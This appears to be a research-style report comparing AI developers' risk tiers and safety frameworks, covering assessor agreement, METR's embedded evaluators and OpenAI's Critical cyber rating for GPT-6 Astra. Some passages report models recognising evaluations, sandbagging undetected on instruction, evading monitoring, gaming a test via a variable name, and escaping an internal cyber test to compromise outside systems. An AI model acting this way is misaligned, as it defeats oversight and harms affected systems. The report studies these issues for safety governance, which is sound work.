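More measurement might not have settled the question. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes the larger investigation behind METR's review. Over 11 weeks, a small team studied test results for released and unreleased models, computing and staffing data, and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and including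 other companies' models reduced it to 1.4.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine it. The two judgments were also not independent, because METR had read Anthropic's conclusion and worked largely from its data. Any mistake in that data would have affected both judgments.

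### Grading companies and their documents

Two other projects have had several people grade AI developers. Neither measures how dangerous a model is, since a company with an excellent safety framework may have a more dangerous model than a company with no framework.

Stelling and colleagues graded the published frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria, using seven possible scores from 0% to 100%. One researcher initially scored three of the four groups of criteria, and another scored the fourth, on how companies govern risk. Two more then reviewed everything, and the team discussed the scores until few disagreements remained. The weighted totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

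This procedure probably made the scores more consistent, but it can't measure how well the graders would have agreed on their own. One person assigned each score first, and the reviewers could see that score. Calculating a kappa would have required at least two people to grade the same frameworks separately before discussing them.

Small disagreements could change the companies' ranking. Stelling and colleagues accept that reasonable people might differ over whether a framework "partially" addresses a criterion, which earns 25%, or "moderately" addresses it, which earns 50%. If all the criteria had equal weight, one such change would move a company's total by 0.4 points, and three would be enough to reverse Meta's one-point lead over Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues publish the quotation and reasoning behind every score, so readers can see where they would have decided differently.

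The Future of Life Institute used a different method for its Summer 2026 index. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators. Each expert graded only the areas they knew and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then converted the letter grades to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.0 for an A, and averaged them. Anthropic came first with 2.66 and Mistral last with 0.33.

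The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so the spread between graders is unknown. An average of 2.0 could come from two experts who both gave a C, or from one who gave an A and one who gave an F. The written comments show some disagreement. For instance, some experts saw little to evaluate in how DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral treat whistleblowers, while others gave weight to the absence of reported retaliation. The index also gives OpenAI's average of 2.28 two different letter grades, a C in the table and a C+ in the text.

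The two projects overlap in one area, the quality of safety frameworks, where five companies have a grade from both:

| Company | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| xAI | 16% | D |

The two rankings differ only in the order of Meta and Google DeepMind, which gives a rank correlation of 0.9. This is limited evidence of agreement, because the rankings cover only five companies and the institute's experts used indicators and background evidence from SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues did their study. The companies had also updated their frameworks between the two assessments. A third project, AI Lab Watch, looks at safety practices more broadly and gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

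The two projects also give very different impressions of how good the frameworks are, since a reader would probably think better of a B- than of 34%. A risk tier depends on whether a company is good enough, and graders can disagree about whether any company is, even when they rank the companies in the same order.

### A study that nobody seems to have done

No published study appears to have had independent teams assign the same AI model to a risk tier. METR's reviews come closest, but each compares only one outside assessor with the developer, on one decision.

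The clinical studies suggest how to design a study of agreement between assessors. Researchers could recruit four teams and give each the same 12 models without safeguards, the same computing budget and two weeks per model. The teams would not see the developer's tier or one another's results. Each team would apply the same written definitions, record each ability separately, and then assign a tier and a percentage probability that the model is above the threshold. The percentages would show whether two teams that assign different tiers disagree substantially or have similar estimates on either side of a cut-off.

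In a second stage, the teams would assign tiers to another 12 models from identical files of test results, much as anaesthetists have classified patients from written cases. Comparing the stages would show where disagreement comes from. If teams usually agree about the files but not about the models they test themselves, they need a common way of testing. If they disagree about the files too, the definitions need rewriting. Half the teams could also receive worked examples first, to test whether training helps as it does with the Glasgow scale.

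The study would need many models close to the thresholds, where agreement is hardest and the decision matters most. Teams would agree easily about a model that can hardly write a program. Before the Opus surveys, Anthropic had asked seven researchers whether its weaker Sonnet 4.5 could do all of a junior researcher's work, and all seven said no.

There may not be enough frontier models to measure agreement precisely. The Toronto study of ASA classes had over 10,000 patients, whereas a handful of companies release a few frontier models a year. If two teams agreed on 10 of 12 models, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 52% to 98%. Researchers could add cases by including unreleased versions from different stages of training. A team that recognizes a famous model may also remember the tier its developer gave it, which an outside team couldn't do for an unreleased version.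 Versions of the same model would be very similar, though, so researchers would learn less from 12 of them than from 12 unrelated models.

### Mistakes that all assessors could share

Even perfect agreement would not show that a tier is right. If every team tests a model badly in the same way, they will agree on a tier that is too low.

Weak elicitation is the more familiar cause. One of Anthropic's tests asks a model to make a piece of software run faster. *Claude Opus 4.6* reports that the model achieved a 190-fold speed-up with the usual scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* reports a 427-fold speed-up for the same model with an experimental scaffold. Anthropic associated a 300-fold speed-up with about 40 hours of an expert's work. Whether a team put Opus 4.6 well above or well below that mark would therefore have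 depended on which scaffold it used.

The scaffold could change which model looks more capable. Claude Mythos Preview, a later and stronger model, achieved a 399-fold speed-up, less than Opus 4.6 did with the experimental scaffold. A shared scale would need a rule for which scaffold counts, or for how much effort testers must put into finding a better one. Requiring every team to use the same scaffold would make their results agree more, but attackers could still use a better one.

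The other cause is a model recognizing a test and behaving differently than it would in real use. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model can consider that it might be in a test without hiding an ability, and an alignment evaluation examines what a model chooses to do rather than what it is capable of. The 96% figure therefore doesn't mean that 96% of test results are wrong, but it does mean that testers can't assume the model believes the situation is real. If the model held back whenever it suspected a test, additional teams would repeat the same mistake.

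Assessors can test directly whether a model behaves differently because it recognizes that it is being evaluated. Anthropic suppressed Opus 4.6's internal representations of being evaluated and examined how the model then behaved, including on a test of biology knowledge. This method requires access to the model's internals, which outside teams rarely have.

### Assessors inside the companies

Some outside teams now have much more access than before. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR was receiving access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people are working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. OpenAI followed in mid-November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce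 and Goodfire), each with its own agreed scope.

These assessors could supply the missing second ratings, but they would have to answer the same question as the company and write down their own tier before reading the company's, as the second doctor does in a good study of the Glasgow scale. At OpenAI, at least two of the four organizations would need to rate the same model for the same danger, and their separate scopes may prevent that.

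METR works at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it could in principle apply each company's definitions to the other's models, which would show how the two sets of tiers correspond. Both companies would have to allow this, and neither has an obvious reason to want its model placed in a higher tier under its rival's definitions.

A second assessor can publish a rating even when much of the evidence behind it is confidential. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the published assessment, because that evidence could help other developers, but METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. A tier and a percentage are conclusions of that kind. OpenAI can likewise remove confidential material and ask for publication to be delayed. Without the confidential evidence, though, readers would be less able to work out why two assessors disagreed.

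Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. Some METR employees also have close friends at AI companies, and METR works in a research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic.

Social ties matter for second ratings because people who often talk to each other tend to share assumptions, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. But METR publicly criticized Anthropic's evidence in May and disputed its reading of a threshold in November, so it is able to disagree. The developer's power to withdraw access is a more serious objection. An assessor that knows a harsh rating might end its access has a reason to be lenient in close cases, where a second rating is most useful.

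Anthropic states that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. The Future of Life Institute found, however, that Google DeepMind and OpenAI had offered to pay outside testers. It also found that other companies disclosed little about whether their testers were free to publish.

Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, said evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat, according to EconoTimes. (Hugging Face is itself in early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.) Of these two requirements, repeatable tests matter most for agreement between assessors. METR's six people in an office can give a second opinion on Anthropic's models, but a third team could check that opinion only if METR's tests work without METR's office access and contacts.

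## AI risk tiers in use, 2023 to 2026

A registry of AI risk tiers would be much smaller than intensive-care registries, which follow millions of patients. It would hold ratings from a few companies, none older than September 2023, when Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It could still record each model's tier, the evidence for that rating, and what changed afterwards.

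### The main assignments

| Date | Model | Rating | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | Level 3, for weapons | Anthropic could not rule out that it had crossed the threshold |
| July 2025 | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent | High, for biology | Precaution |
| February 2026 | OpenAI's first High-rated cyber model | High, for cyberattacks | OpenAI "treated" it as High |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Critical, for cyberattacks | Benchmarks and expert tests |

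In April 2025, OpenAI thought its most advanced models could not pose severe risks, even without safeguards. Two months later, its executives expected upcoming models to reach High for biology (Fortune, 2025). By September 2026, Astra was at the top of the cyber scale.

Tiers assigned as a precaution are a poor record of what models can do. Suppose a developer moves a model up a tier whenever it sees at least a 20% chance that the model has crossed a threshold. If ten models each have a 30% chance, all ten move up, but only about three have crossed the threshold. This policy is sensible for choosing safeguards, because missing a dangerous model is much worse than adding an unnecessary filter.

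Rating a model High as a precaution also takes little extra work after the first time, because OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards from one release to the next. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads Anthropic's current policy as requiring the third level's protections for essentially all its new models, in which case that level no longer distinguishes between them.

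### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It confirmed the rating on 1 September and released the model two days later.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra got full marks on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that exposure to old flaws in training had inflated the result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different one and used that instead. On 20 flaws that became public after its training data ended, Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model rated High.

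OpenAI's experts then had Astra attack widely used software without giving it any ideas. After 29 hours, it broke out of a copy of a browser that lacked some of the public version's protections. After another 12 hours, it had an attack that worked on the public version. In a hardened operating system, it went from an ordinary user's rights to full control within 12 hours.

It is debatable whether this meets the written definition, and a stricter reader could have left Astra at High. Both routes to Critical require success against hardened targets, and one requires "many" such systems, but these expert tests covered one browser and one operating system. The security company Irregular also tested Astra. The successful attacks in its tests used unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but none succeeded against fully hardened targets.

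### What changed after the rating

A break-in that summer makes the rating's effects hard to isolate. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how models with reduced safeguards escaped from an internal cyber test and compromised systems at Hugging Face. Astra was not involved. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks to secure its research systems, so the pause isn't clearly an effect of Astra's rating.

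OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) links one safety measure directly to the rating. After deciding on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, the company extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with software tools. It also paused work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules. At release, it limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests in tests with jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol.

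Under a stronger rule in its April 2025 framework, OpenAI would halt further development if a model reached Critical, until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. It also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Instead, it announced a rewrite on 18 August and rated Astra under the old definitions two weeks later. It held back its largest training run until 28 August but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. Whether OpenAI kept to its rule depends on whether the safeguards it described in August amounted to the missing Critical standard, and nobody outside the company had to approve them.

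The break-in is the closest thing to a bad outcome in this registry, and it happened before OpenAI had rated any model Critical. Constantin reports that OpenAI had underestimated what the escaped model could do and so was not monitoring it. The break-in shows that a model can cause harm during testing, before the safeguards for its release apply, but one event can't show that the tiers predict badly.

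### Above the top tier

OpenAI has no cyber rating above Critical. If Astra's successor could break into ten times as many hardened systems, it would get the same rating. OpenAI had already removed the two lowest levels, Low and Medium, so a model can now be Critical, High or below High.

Test results can still distinguish models in the same tier. On Irregular's set of 226 attacks on real software and hardware, Astra succeeded at 86 (38%) and Sol at 34 (15%). Neither succeeded at any of the seven hardest, which leaves room to measure a stronger model.

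Models in the top tier can also differ in ways that a cyber rating isn't designed to measure. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, because it has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform in tests, it could do so undetected. A model that did this without being told to might get too low a rating.

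OpenAI now seems to consider monitoring important enough for its own threshold. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarizes the company's proposal that the industry's first common check should concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI did not specify where the threshold should be or how a developer would pass.

### Changes to the tiers

Both companies have repeatedly changed their definitions and the duties attached to them. The table sorts the main changes into four types, using the version history in Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI's list of changes. A clarification makes the wording more precise without changing which models cross a threshold. A recalibration adjusts a threshold or test to fit new evidence. A relaxation requires less of the developer for the same model, and a tightening requires more. Some of the labels are debatable.

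| Company and date | Change | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of three | Relaxation |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | Adds a threshold for help to state weapons programmes and splits the AI-research threshold in two | Recalibration |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Drops Low and Medium, which had played no part in decisions | Clarification |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Stops tracking persuasion and moves nuclear and radiological risks to a research list | Relaxation |
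| OpenAI, April 2025 | Assesses safeguards directly instead of repeating capability tests on the protected model | Recalibration |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Allows weaker safeguards if a competitor has weaker ones | Relaxation, under conditions |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Excludes more kinds of insider from the third level's security standard | Relaxation |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Replaces its levels with a "strong argument" for safety and adds regular risk reports | Mostly relaxation |
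| Anthropic, early April 2026 | Explains that "doubling" refers to AI progress, not researchers' productivity | Clarification |
| Anthropic, late April 2026 | Lets its oversight trust request outside reviews | Tightening |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | Rewrites the threshold for new weapons | Recalibration |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Requires more monitoring and isolation during training | Tightening |

Applying the old and new versions to the same models would sort the changes more reliably, but no company has published such a comparison.

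Anthropic gave plausible reasons for its first relaxation. In 2024 it finished a round of tests three days late and argued that the extra time had allowed better elicitation. It also admitted that some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, and that in one field the tests weren't designed to establish the safety margin in its policy. The delay was minor, but Anthropic itself extended the deadline it had missed, and a common scale would need someone else to make that decision.

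The timing of the May 2025 change is harder to defend. Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its third level, a change it called minor, eight days before it first put a model at that level. Staff may have found the old standard unrealistic while preparing the safeguards, or they may have needed an easier one, and the dates fit both explanations. The third version of the policy seems to have restored some of the protection, since thezvi notes with approval that it covers insider threats.

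OpenAI also had reasons for some of its relaxations. It moved nuclear risks to the research list because outsiders can't properly study classified weapons work and a bomb needs materials and equipment that a model can't supply. The original framework, which AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* dates to 18 December 2023, limited release and development by risk level. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, thezvi liked its use of one threshold for release and another for further training. In the 2025 revision, OpenAI began reporting on capabilities and safeguards separately, and its announcement says both reports inform release decisions. The Decoder noted that this revision followed reports that OpenAI had made its safety reviews much shorter. OpenAI's head of preparedness replied that automation had helped it strike a good balance.

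The 2026 rewrite responds to a gap in the old framework, which focused on the release of models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, calls for structured safety documents before developers continue certain major training runs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and release. These practices are stricter than before, but the rewrite's effect on the tiers depends on its final wording.

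### The dispute over version 3.0

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its safety policy is the most contested change. An early version of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three companies' policies, all of which included conditions for halting development. According to thezvi, Anthropic's new policy sets no requirement that a model must meet before release. Anthropic promises to make a strong argument for safety in some circumstances, but it judges the strength of that argument itself. He objects that a company can always produce an argument that convinces itself. In his view, the old levels were valuable because they constrained the company, or at least forced it to admit when it broke a promise.

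Two weeks after publishing its sabotage report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic raised its AI-research threshold. It replaced the junior-researcher threshold, which had become hard to rule out, with a much higher one, doubling the pace of AI progress. This is the opposite of score inflation, because models became more capable while their recorded tier stayed the same. Anthropic kept part of the old duty by promising regular risk reports and adding a category for sabotage inside AI companies. thezvi would like another threshold between the abilities of Opus 4.6 and the new threshold.

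Holden Karnofsky, who explained the change for Anthropic, sees an advantage in risk reports that can't block a release, because their writers have less reason to play down the risks. thezvi accepts this point. Medical evidence also supports it, since records of illness became less reliable once they affected payments, published death rates or a patient's place in a queue. But a score with no consequences can't protect anyone unless someone else reads the report and is able to stop the release.

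### Clauses about competitors

OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

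Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of dangerous requests and a competitor's block 80%. If the other conditions hold, OpenAI could lower its rate to just above 80%. If a third company then released a similar model that blocked 50%, OpenAI's minimum would fall again. The minimum therefore depends on the least careful developer, and each reduction can look harmless compared with what is already available.

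This effect is possible but undocumented. OpenAI has to announce any use of the clause, and in its accounts of Astra it describes stronger safeguards and mentions no such adjustment.

Anthropic's promises also depend on its competitors. According to thezvi's summary, Anthropic commits to the strong argument when it is in the lead, and to at least matching competitors that have strong safeguards. He finds no promise for the situation he considers most likely, in which a close competitor has weaker safeguards.

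American liver transplant rules similarly tie cancer patients' points to the median score of other recipients. That makes sense for a queue, where only a patient's position relative to others matters. But AI safeguards have to stop attacks, and safeguards slightly better than a competitor's may not be enough to do that.

### Which way the incentives push

Hospitals in the earlier examples usually gained from recording more illness. An AI developer may gain from a higher or a lower rating.

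The costs of a high rating are partly documented. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitors, or about $20 million for every $100 million of computing. It also reports "great cost and delays" to its research from the new security standards, although both the break-in and Astra's rating contributed to these.

The benefits of a high rating are less certain. When an OpenAI model first reached High for cyberattacks in February 2026, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the rating on Twitter. Blockchain News' *OpenAI Achieves High Cybersecurity Rating and Launches $10 Million API Credit Initiative* called it a "significant stride" and a milestone, treating a warning about what attackers could do as a mark of quality. It is documented that some people read the rating as an advertisement, but any claim that this brought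 in customers or affected the rating itself is conjecture.

Models would tend to cluster just below the thresholds if developers cared most about costs, and would get high ratings on thin evidence if developers cared most about publicity. Anthropic's estimate of just under 2 for its research speed-up, against a threshold of 2, fits the first pattern. OpenAI's rating of Astra fits the second, but it also fits ordinary caution. Researchers would need many more ratings to tell these explanations apart.

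The rise in Astra's cyber rating appears to reflect a rise in ability rather than inflation. Its results improved on Irregular's own tests as well as on OpenAI's.

In its biology tests, OpenAI counts a refusal as a correct answer so that refusals can't hide a dangerous ability. On a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge with a threshold of 80%, Astra scored 63% before this adjustment and 90% after it. If OpenAI left out the 16 refused questions instead, the score would be 38 out of 44, or 86%.

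A model that learns to refuse more can therefore get a higher danger score without any gain in biology capability, and OpenAI attributes the large jumps in some scores mostly to safety training. To that extent the scores are inflated, though OpenAI discloses this and the inflation errs on the side of caution. The High rating doesn't depend on the refusal adjustment alone, because Astra passed the thresholds on two of the four tests without it. But the adjusted scores are a poor measure of progress from one model to the next.

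### Other uses of the tiers

Journalists have already used the tiers for purposes they don't suit. In June 2025, Fortune described High as OpenAI's highest risk tier, although Critical was above it. The article also referred to people with no scientific background, but OpenAI's definition concerns people with basic technical training. Blockchain News presented the High cyber rating as a sign of defensive strength, although the rating indicates an ability that could help attackers.

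A capability tier is also easy to mistake for a statement of total risk. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* warns against this, pointing out that the standard version refuses advanced cyber tasks. OpenAI's tests show how misleading the tier could be:

| Share of requested demonstration attacks completed | GPT-5.6 Sol (High) | Astra (Critical) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard access | 5% | 2.4% |
| Access for vetted defenders | 90% | 92% |

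With standard access, the higher-tier model gave less help. This doesn't make Astra safer overall, since someone might get past its safeguards or steal the model. But an insurer who set prices by tier alone would miss the effect of access.

Company terms now also appear in legal compliance documents. OpenAI (2026) says its Frontier Governance Framework applies relevant parts of its voluntary approach to California's law and the European Code of Practice. So far this reuse is limited to a company's own document, but OpenAI is also asking governments for harmonized frameworks, which could bring some company definitions into law.

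Legal force may change how companies write their policies. thezvi wonders whether Anthropic calls its plans "public goals" instead of commitments to avoid violating California and New York law. He offers no evidence for this, but companies have an incentive to do so if a regulator can punish a broken commitment but not a missed goal.

### How often a scale would need recalibration

In November 2026, METR reported that the length of software task that AI models complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months. (It measures length by the time a skilled person would need.) At that pace, task length grows by a factor of 2 raised to the number of months divided by 3.6:

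| Interval | Growth in task length | Example of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | Anthropic's original time between tests |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | Anthropic's interval from October 2024 |
| 12 months | 10 times | The longest OpenAI's 2025 framework allows between reviews |
| 16 months | 22 times | From OpenAI's April 2025 framework to the announced rewrite |

The last row is only an illustration, because METR's current pace may not apply to the whole of that period. Even so, annual reviews might suit an intensive-care score, but AI models would change greatly between them. A scale's owners would have to review it more than three times a year to keep growth between reviews below a factor of two.

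They would not have to move every threshold each time. A threshold that marks the point at which a model can help a novice make a weapon stays valid even when many models pass it. It needs changing when the link between ability and harm changes, for example because defences improve. Moving it only because the newest models have crossed it would hide the rise in ability that the scale should record.

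The top of the scale needs revising sooner. OpenAI's cyber ratings went from the first High to the first Critical in just under seven months. At the pace METR measured, the length of tasks that AI models can complete doubles about twice in that time. If models took as long to move through each later tier, OpenAI would need a new top tier about twice a year. That estimate is based on one company and one kind of risk, and METR's tasks are mostly software work, not cyberattacks.

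Tests become obsolete fastest. For Astra, OpenAI retired the two cyber tests it had used to assess the High level because models had become too good at them. It also introduced a test of reverse engineering (working out how software functions without its source code). Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks when given four attempts at each, so the new test already had almost no room to measure further improvement.

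Replacing tests can make models hard to compare over time, even when the risk tiers stay the same. OpenAI retired two biology tests after running them on Astra one last time, and introduced three new ones. Astra did worse than Sol on both old tests but scored higher, 0.40 compared with 0.30, on a new test of predicting how changes to a protein affect its function. One of the old tests had a flaw that may have distorted earlier results, because some versions of the model had worked out from a variable's name how many correct answers to expect. A reader who had only Sol's old results and Astra's new ones could not tell whether a difference in scores came from the model or the test.
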